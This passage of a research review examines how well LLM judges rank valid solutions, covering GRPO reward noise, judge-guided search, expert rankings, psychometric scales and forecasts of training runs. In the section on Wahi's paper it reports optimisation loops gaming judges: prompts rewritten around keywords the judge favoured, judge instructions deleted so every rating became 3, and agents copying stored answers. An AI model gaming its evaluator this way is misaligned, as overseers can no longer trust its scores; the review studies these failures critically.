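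A common training method could make this worse. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates about the same size even when the candidates are almost equally good. In the model above, true quality accounts for a share r² of the variance in scores, which is 50% at a spread of 5% and only 4% at a spread of 1%. At the 1% spread, the updates would still be large but would consist mostly of the judge's errors.

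This account of training is an inference. Landesberg did not run a training loop, and neither he nor Wang and colleagues tracked a judge's accuracy as a model's candidates converged. Accuracy might not decline, since harder tasks or more varied sampling could keep the gaps between candidates wide. A developer could check by measuring the judge's accuracy on new candidates at regular points in training.

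Wang and colleagues argue that better responses should get higher rewards, and that the difference in reward should reflect the difference in quality. They had a reward model compare responses in pairs and used each response's number of wins as its reward. On AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of chat responses, the model trained with these rewards scored 41.3%, compared with 35.8% when the reward model's probabilities were used as rewards.

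However, the number of wins only loosely reflects how much better one solution is than another. With perfect verdicts, routes of 100, 101 and 150 km get two, one and zero wins. The reward drops as much between the first two routes, which differ by 1 km, as between the last two, which differ by 49 km. When the objective can be computed, as route length can, a developer can avoid this by basing the reward on it directly.

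### Search guided by LLM judges

Judges can also guide a search over many rounds, with each round starting from the solutions the judges preferred in the previous one. Two papers reach very different conclusions about whether this works.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from a system called MADE. One language model breaks the task into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. Another model, GPT-4.1 nano in most tests, writes four candidate solutions. GPT-4o then marks each requirement as met or unmet and suggests improvements. The system keeps the candidates that meet the most requirements, revises them using the suggestions, and repeats this for three rounds.

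On DevAI, a set of software development tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% before these rounds to 61.9% after them. On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests whether models follow complicated instructions, 95% of responses met every constraint, compared with 72% when GPT-4.1 nano answered directly. On a chart-drawing benchmark, MADE scored 59.9 out of 100 when the judge gave suggestions along with its scores and 54.3 when it gave only scores.

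*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using automated loops to improve the prompts of AI agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. In one case, an LLM judge checked whether an agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a formula containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

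Another loop was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference scores. The optimiser deleted the judge's instructions, the judge's output became unreadable, and the software replaced every rating with a 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop accepted the change. Average error was the wrong measure for a judge meant to choose between solutions, because a judge that rates everything 3 has zero within-task correlation with quality and can't choose between them.

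The two papers differ mainly in how their results were checked. On two of MADE's four benchmarks, including the chart-drawing one, the judge that guided the search also produced the reported scores, so an optimiser that had learned the judge's preferences would also have scored higher. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's scores were mostly consistent, but a consistent judge can still be biased. On DevAI, more requirements were met, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, or from two of the 55 tasks to one. A drop of one task is no evidence of harm, but the search did not increase the number of tasks solved completely either.

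Wahi could compare the loops' scores with human reviewers' decisions, and this comparison revealed the keyword trick. But his evidence consists of incidents from ten small test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often. Some of the failures had little to do with the judge, as when agents found stored answers and copied them. A language model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores for the code ratings.

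The tasks differ too. It is easy to check whether a chart has a title, and a candidate can hardly pass that check without one. It is much harder to tell whether two explanations agree, which leaves more room for exploiting the judge's biases. Both papers could therefore be right about their own tasks.

Neither shows that a judge can guide a search towards better valid solutions. MADE's score is the share of requirements met, so every valid solution gets the maximum score, and the search can stop as soon as it finds one. A longer list of requirements would not help unless one of them concerned the objective, such as a route's total distance.

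Wahi recommends treating the judge as an adviser whose approval can't override fixed checks, and testing each change on cases not used for optimisation. On his largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the optimiser had not merely memorised cases. But the same LLM judge scored both groups, so changes that exploited its preferences could have raised both scores.

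Routing tasks would allow a cleaner test. The tester would let a judge guide the search without showing it the route lengths, then compute the length of the route the judge chose in each round. If the judge's scores kept rising after the routes stopped getting shorter, the search would be exploiting the judge's errors.

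## Tasks with no known best solution

A program can calculate the length of a route or measure how fast another program runs. Most research plans, business strategies and holiday itineraries have no score that a program can compute in this way, and nobody can say how good the best possible one would be. To test evaluators on these tasks, the tester needs other evidence that one valid solution is better than another. Some kinds of evidence rank solutions more reliably than others, and only some show how much better one solution is.

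### Best-known values and bounds

The easiest case is a task with a computable objective but no proven optimum. The objective still ranks solutions, and the tester can create quality gaps of almost any size between them. Only the distance from the optimum is uncertain, so treating the best-known value as the optimum is misleading.

### Better on one criterion and worse on none

When a task has no objective, the tester can list the criteria that matter and look for pairs in which one solution is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists say the better solution dominates the other. For example, two research plans might have the same cost, sample and methods, but one finishes two months sooner. The ranking then holds whatever weight a reader gives each criterion. Usami and colleagues used the same principle to build their checklist-based graded set.

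Dominance shows which of two solutions is better but not by how much. The tester can limit the size of the gap only by limiting the weights on the criteria. If one solution's only advantage is finishing two months sooner, and that is worth between 5,000 and 20,000 to the sponsor, the gap is also between 5,000 and 20,000. Pairs in which one solution dominates also become rare as the number of criteria grows. If two solutions differ independently on k criteria, the probability that one of them is better on all k is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 25% for three criteria, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

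The label can be wrong if the list of criteria leaves something out. For example, a plan with an extra safeguard may win on every listed criterion but be harder to carry out. Even correct labels test only part of the skill, because an evaluator can succeed by counting the criteria on which each solution wins. Most choices between open-ended solutions also involve weighing a gain on one criterion against a loss on another.

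### A research plan weakened in two steps

In controlled weakening, the tester takes a good solution and makes it worse in a way they understand. Suppose a courier firm wants to know how much fuel a new routing program saves. It has 40 vans, five at each of eight depots. The brief requires an eight-week trial with all 40 vans, random allocation, and an estimate with a 95% confidence interval.

In the original plan, every van uses the old program for four weeks and the new one for four, in random order, and the analysis compares each van with itself. In the first weakened plan, 20 randomly chosen vans use the new program for all eight weeks, and the analysis compares them with the other 20. In the second, the vans at four randomly chosen depots use the new program, and the analysis compares those depots with the other four.

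Suppose that the vans' average fuel use varies with a standard deviation of 10%, that a quarter of this variance comes from differences between depots, and that each van's use varies from week to week by another 10%. The standard errors of the estimated saving, in percentage points, are

original: √(100 × (1/4 + 1/4) / 40) = 1.1

first weakening: √((100 + 100/8) × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 3.4

second weakening: √((25 + 75/5 + 100/40) × (1/4 + 1/4)) = 4.6

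If the true saving is 5%, the three plans have about a 99%, a 32% and a less than 20% chance of detecting it.

All three plans meet the brief, give an unbiased estimate and report a valid interval. An evaluator that looks for mistakes will find none in the weakened plans, but the same vans and weeks could have produced a far more precise estimate. The first weakened plan would need 360 vans to match the original's precision.

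The first step triples the standard error, while the second raises it by 37%. A formula gives the sizes here, but most open-ended work has no such formula, so a tester who reports that an evaluator notices "one step" can't say how large that step is.

Weakening a plan can easily introduce a visible flaw. Suppose the original plan states that the trial has a 99% chance of detecting a 5% saving. If the tester changes the design but leaves that sentence in, the first weakened plan contains a false claim. In the second weakened plan, the analysis has to treat the depots as the units. If it still treats the vans as independent, the standard error will be about 3.4 instead of 4.6, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. This error is well known, so an evaluator that only detects errors could reject the plan. If the brief had required a good chance of detecting a 5% saving, both weakened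 plans would be invalid.

A change that the tester intends as a weakening may be an improvement. For example, if drivers carry habits from one program to the other, switching programs distorts the comparison, and the first weakened plan may be the best of the three. The brief should therefore state that habits don't carry over. The tester can also give each plan to a specialist who hasn't seen the others, and drop any plan in which the specialist finds an error.

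### Earlier and later drafts

Revision histories are an easy source of pairs, but ranking the versions by date assumes that revision improves a solution, which is often false. In the programs that Seo and colleagues timed, people's edits to human-written code slowed it by over 10% more often than they sped it up by that much. The tester also can't control how much the two versions differ in quality, since a revision may fix a comma or replace the whole approach. Later drafts are often longer and more polished, so an evaluator may pick them out by those features instead of by the quality of the solution.

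In *LLM-SAP*, an early study of machine-written plans, Wang and Zhong (2023) asked language models how a household robot should respond to hazards, such as a child reaching for a hot pot. GPT-3.5 wrote a plan, Claude-2 scored and criticised it, and GPT-3.5 revised it. Both Claude-2 and the human raters preferred the revised plan to the original every time.

The human verdicts support the assumed order in this case. Claude-2's verdicts are weaker evidence, because the revisions were based on its own criticism. The revised plans were also more detailed, so a judge that favours detail would have given the same verdicts.

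### Expert rankings

Experts can rank solutions that no formula can score. Their votes determine the order but don't measure how much better one solution is than another, and they may reflect taste or shared mistakes.

For *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked travel professionals to compare itineraries. The researchers generated plans with three language models and kept only pairs in which both plans passed checks for format and common sense, such as opening hours and the order of events. Three experts judged each of the 1,468 pairs, either choosing the better plan or answering that neither was satisfactory, and the majority answer became the label. The dataset comes close to testing evaluators only on valid solutions, as far as rules can establish validity.

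The table compares LLM judges with the majority vote. The judges either scored each plan from 0 to 100 or compared the two plans directly. The column that counts ties as half right is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Judge | Separate scores, ties wrong | Separate scores, ties left out | Separate scores, ties half right | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 57.1% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
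| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 61.2% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 60.8% | 59.2% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 54.6% | 54.3% | 54.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks lowest in the first column and highest in the second because it gave both plans the same score about 30% of the time. When ties get half credit, separate scoring and direct comparison are about equally accurate for every judge. Landesberg, by contrast, found a 20-point advantage for direct comparison when GPT-5 judged pairs of chat responses.

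All the accuracies are low. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 213 pairs, which would give a standard error of 3.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60% is therefore better than guessing, but the 54.5% of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and most of the differences between judges could be due to chance.

It is unclear how much of this weakness is due to the judges. Two experts gave the same answer on only 71.7% of pairs, and all three agreed on 59.0%, so many of the plans may have been almost equally good. Without a measure of the quality gap, a study can't tell whether judges did poorly because they lack skill or because the plans were close in quality.

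Qu and colleagues try to correct for the experts' disagreement. They assume that each expert gives the true answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the two remaining answers at random. Two experts then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)² / 2

Setting this to 71.7% gives r = 84%. They apply the correction to their own scorer, which combines fixed rules with a language model's ratings using weights they fitted to the experts' choices. The scorer matched the labels on 60.3% of pairs, which they convert to 68.9% agreement with the true order.

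The converted figure is probably too high, because the conversion treats each label as one expert's answer when the labels are majority votes. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three experts is correct about 96% of the time, and the converted figure falls to about 62%.

A scorer this weak on single pairs can still rank whole systems. Experts preferred GPT-5.4's plans to those of an untrained Qwen3-14B 70.1% of the time, and to those of three successively better-trained versions 54.9%, 50.4% and 47.7% of the time. The corresponding rates for Qu and colleagues' scorer were 72.6%, 58.7%, 51.5% and 45.9%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many pairs, so success in ranking systems is weak evidence that a judge can choose between two plans.

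As early as 2023, Wang and Zhong compared LLM judges with human rankings of plans. GPT-4 and Claude-2 each matched the human order on 53 of 70 pairs, or 75.7%. Each put only 4 of 46 groups of four in exactly the human order. With groups of six, GPT-4 matched none of 22 and Claude-2 matched one.

The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because larger groups are bound to score lower on this all-or-nothing measure. A judge with an independent 75.7% chance of ordering each pair correctly would get all six pairs in a group of four right only 19% of the time, and all 15 pairs in a group of six right 1.5% of the time. Counting the correctly ordered pairs within each group would be more informative.

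Each pair also contained one plan from a model given a prompt about anticipating danger and one from the same model without that prompt. People preferred the plan written with the prompt in about 83% of pairs, so a judge that always recognised and chose that plan would have beaten both GPT-4 and Claude-2. Wang and Zhong also did not restrict the test to error-free plans. They describe some of GPT-3.5's plans as chaotic in their logic, so the judges could succeed partly by spotting errors.

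### Human ratings as a scale

Models from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes, can produce a scale from human ratings by separating the quality of an answer from the strictness of the rater. Two studies from 2026 apply such models to LLM judges, and both show that human ratings are hard to use in place of a measured gap.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates the underlying quality of summaries, chat responses and generated images from the scores of seven judges. It defines a judge's discrimination breadth as the median estimated quality of the items the judge gave its highest score, minus the median for the items it gave its lowest. The discrimination breadth ratio is the judge's breadth divided by that of human raters.

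The ratio was above 1 in 136 of 140 combinations of judge and criterion. Choi and colleagues call judges with a ratio above 1 "insensitive" and take the result to mean that the judges perceive a wider range of quality than people do. However, the ratio doesn't measure sensitivity in the sense used for the discrimination curve.

Suppose two judges both rank a normally distributed set of answers perfectly. One gives the top score to the better half and the bottom score to the rest. The median answers in these two groups lie 0.67 standard deviations above and below average, so this judge's breadth is 1.35. The other judge gives the top and bottom scores only to the best and worst 10%, so its breadth is 3.29. That is 2.4 times the first judge's breadth, despite their identical rankings. A ratio above 1 may therefore mean only that a judge reserves extreme scores for extreme cases, which is a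 matter of its decision criterion.

The highest ratios, 3.5 to 4.4, came from judging the visual quality of edited images. But on the image tasks, the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with people's, compared with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges may be assessing different aspects of the images than people do. If so, a wide spread of estimates doesn't show that the judges can tell which images are better.

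Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a related model on 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model is

ln[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − rater strictness − criterion strictness − threshold for c

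Cong and colleagues fitted it separately to the human and machine ratings and compared the two sets of quality estimates. The correlation was 0.372, which they describe as moderate. If the estimates are jointly normal, the two panels put about 62% of random pairs of summaries in the same order.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the human raters, whose selection affected the result far more than the selection of judges. Keeping only the seven judge models with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation from 0.371 to 0.408. Then keeping only the three experts among the eight human raters raised it to 0.688, which corresponds to about 75% of pairs in the same order. These figures pool summaries of 100 different articles, so they may overstate how well the judges rank summaries of the same article.

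The second finding gives reason to doubt that a unanimous expert vote means a wide gap and a split vote a narrow one. Cong and colleagues estimated how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion by measuring how far its ratings strayed from the model's predictions. The correlation between people and machines on this measure was only 0.145. Among the experts and larger models, the rank correlation was 0.092. On consistency with the article, 74.7% of cases were hard for the models by this measure and 50.8% for people. On coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. A curve that plots a model's accuracy against human agreement may therefore reflect where people disagree more than what the model can distinguish.

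Scales based on human judgement also fail if the judges share a mistake. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks. Their historical example is the ether, the medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists might have agreed closely on which of two research plans was better and still been wrong.

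### Outcomes measured later

Some plans have results that anyone can measure after the plans are carried out. The tester shows the evaluator two such plans, either before the results are available or with the results hidden, and asks which will turn out better. The results then show which plan was better and by how much, in real units.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this design to language model training in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They trained a small model 72 times, varying three things: the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model; the length of the cooldown, the final phase in which the learning rate falls; and whether a code change froze part of the model from step 150 of 500. They ran each of the 12 combinations with six random seeds. They judged each run by its final loss, which measures prediction errors in units called nats.

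The judges saw the settings of two runs and the first 20% of their loss curves. In some conditions, they also saw a description of the code change. They gave the probability that the first run would end with the lower loss. Zhao and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They scored only pairs whose final losses differed by more than 0.006 nats, about the standard deviation between seeds in a pilot. This left 60 pairs that differed in learning rate, 33 in cooldown and 36 in code.

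| Method | Learning rate | Cooldown | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the run that is ahead at 20% | 100% | 45% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, curves and settings | 100% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with description | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, curves and settings | 100% | 77% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5, with description | 100% | 73% | 100% |

The learning-rate pairs don't measure the judges' understanding, because the run that was ahead at 20% always won. The cooldown and the code change took effect only later, so the early curves didn't help the judges predict the winner.

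Claude Opus 5 ordered 73 to 77% of the cooldown pairs correctly, even though the longer cooldown lowered the final loss by only 0.011 nats on average. However, the 33 pairs are not independent tests of its judgement. Without the description, its score and GPT-5.6 Sol's add up to almost exactly 100%, which would happen if Claude nearly always favoured the longer cooldown and GPT-5.6 Sol the shorter one. The two models' separate forecasts of each run's loss support this explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol expected a longer cooldown to do harm. Claude's score may therefore reflect a single correct belief about cooldown, and GPT-5.6 Sol's a single mistaken one, each applied to many pairs.

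The perfect scores on the code change have a similar weakness. Freezing part of the model always raised the loss, so a judge could succeed by assuming that any described change does harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore did 72 more training runs. In half of the main pairs, the described change froze part of the model. In the other half, both runs started with that part frozen and the described change unfroze it, which lowered the loss. A judge that assumed every change does harm would now score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 35.

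Testers who weaken good answers can copy this control. If the edited version is always worse, an evaluator can choose correctly just by recognising the edit. But it can be hard to find a change that helps. Zhao and colleagues first tried eight changes to a well-tuned setup, and none improved it by the margin they had set, so they created a handicap and then removed it.

Claude Opus 5 also did better when it compared two runs directly than when it forecast each one separately. On the 13 cooldown pairs for which it had given usable forecasts from the curves and settings, its direct comparisons were right 92% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the same runs by its forecasts, the rankings were right 42% of the time. The sample is small, but the result fits Landesberg's finding that separate scores can hide distinctions a judge can make.

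Later outcomes can mislead because luck affects them. Repeating a run with the same seed on a different computer changed the loss by 0.01 to 0.02 nats midway through training. If differences of that size persist to the end, they could reverse the ranking in some of the cooldown pairs, and even a perfect judge of the settings would not score 100%. Repeating each plan and comparing the averages would give more reliable labels, but few firms can repeat a strategy enough times to do this.

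Archives of past results take fewer resources to use but may contain few informative pairs. In 24 groups of earlier training runs, Zhao and colleagues paired the current leader with each challenger at three points early in training. Only 39 of 603 challengers finished clearly ahead. Claude Opus 5, given the curves and the settings, picked 16 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked 10. Scoring all 603 pairs would have rewarded always choosing the leader.

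An outcome may also depend on more than the quality of the plan. Qu and colleagues deployed their trained model in a travel-planning service, where users accepted 16.1% of its plans, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced. The increase may reflect better itineraries, fewer invalid plans or both. The acceptance rate is a good measure for the business, but a tester can use it as the label in a test on valid solutions only after removing the invalid ones.

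### Whether a curve from routing or code carries over

Routing and code are convenient because their answers are certain, but developers also want to know how an evaluator will judge open-ended work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people can't judge a task reliably, developers can't measure performance directly and have to predict how a skill will generalise. A discrimination curve from routing would be much more valuable if it supported such a prediction.

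It might, because some weaknesses have little to do with the subject, such as favouring the first solution or following a note that calls one solution refined. A judge that prefers one of two identical routes has a fault that could also affect its choice between research plans. The two kinds of task also require some of the same reasoning. To see what is wrong with the weaker fuel trials, an evaluator has to ask what else the firm could have done with the same vans, as it does when comparing delivery plans.

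Some skills carry over, at least in part. Zhao and colleagues applied their method to AI agents that carry out research, using each agent's best score so far as its curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the early results of several agents on each task and ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Their rankings correlated with the actual order at 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method.

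But the two models forecast a single agent's progress no better than if they had assumed no further improvement, though they had done far better than that assumption on ordinary training losses. Even within model training, a model could forecast one kind of curve well and another poorly. Zhao and colleagues score a perfect forecast 1 and a forecast that repeats the last value 0. On the loss curves of fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.65. On the reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15.

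Training on one kind of curve could worsen forecasts of another. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to forecast from past runs, then enlarged its training set from 918 to 8,727 runs, mostly by adding loss curves. When the model's only extra information was the numeric settings, its score on fine-tuning losses rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but its score on rewards fell from −0.08 to −0.64.

Evidence from judges supports the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues found that the breadth ratio depended mainly on the task, and that larger models did not consistently come closer to the human value. Paul and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on correctness was barely better than chance at recognising the faster of two programs. Going from judging correctness to judging speed is a much smaller step than going from routes to research plans.

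It is also possible that a judge with a poor routing curve would still choose the right fuel trial. It might be unable to add up 42 distances without a calculator but have learned from textbooks that comparing each van with itself is more precise than comparing two groups of vans. Another judge might score almost perfectly on routes by running a short program, which wouldn't help it judge a plan that can't be scored with a formula.

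The case against transfer is currently stronger, because skills have failed to carry over between tasks much more similar than routing and open-ended work. However, none of these studies tests transfer from routing to open-ended work, and until one does, a routing curve is evidence only about routing. A bias found in routing is a good reason to look for the same bias in other tasks, but it doesn't measure the bias there.

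### An experiment that would test transfer

The experiment needs many evaluators and at least three kinds of task.

1. Take 30 or more evaluators from as many model families as possible, including reward models and people. Models from the same family are likely to share strengths and weaknesses, so they count as less than independent evidence.

2. Test them all on valid pairs of routes and programs, on pairs whose measured quality they can't see, and on open-ended plans that experts have ranked. The second kind could include fuel trials with different standard errors and training runs with known final losses. It separates two possible causes of failure, since an evaluator might cope with an unfamiliar subject but not with the lack of a calculation, or the reverse.

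3. Measure each evaluator's sensitivity on every kind of task, with equal-quality pairs to separate it from the decision criterion. Also test how well each evaluator finds errors. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a simple correlation between routing and research plans would prove little. The useful question is whether routing scores predict plan scores among evaluators that are equally good at finding errors.

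4. Write down the predictions before collecting verdicts on the open-ended plans. With 30 independent evaluators, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Noise in the scores also hides part of any real link. If each score has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as 0.49. The tester can estimate the reliability by splitting each test in half and comparing the results.

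5. Train copies of one model on different comparisons. One copy learns from pairs of valid routes, another from pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third gets no extra training. If the first copy improves most on the research plans, the tasks probably share a skill that training can strengthen. If it improves only on routes, developers will need a separate curve for each kind of work.
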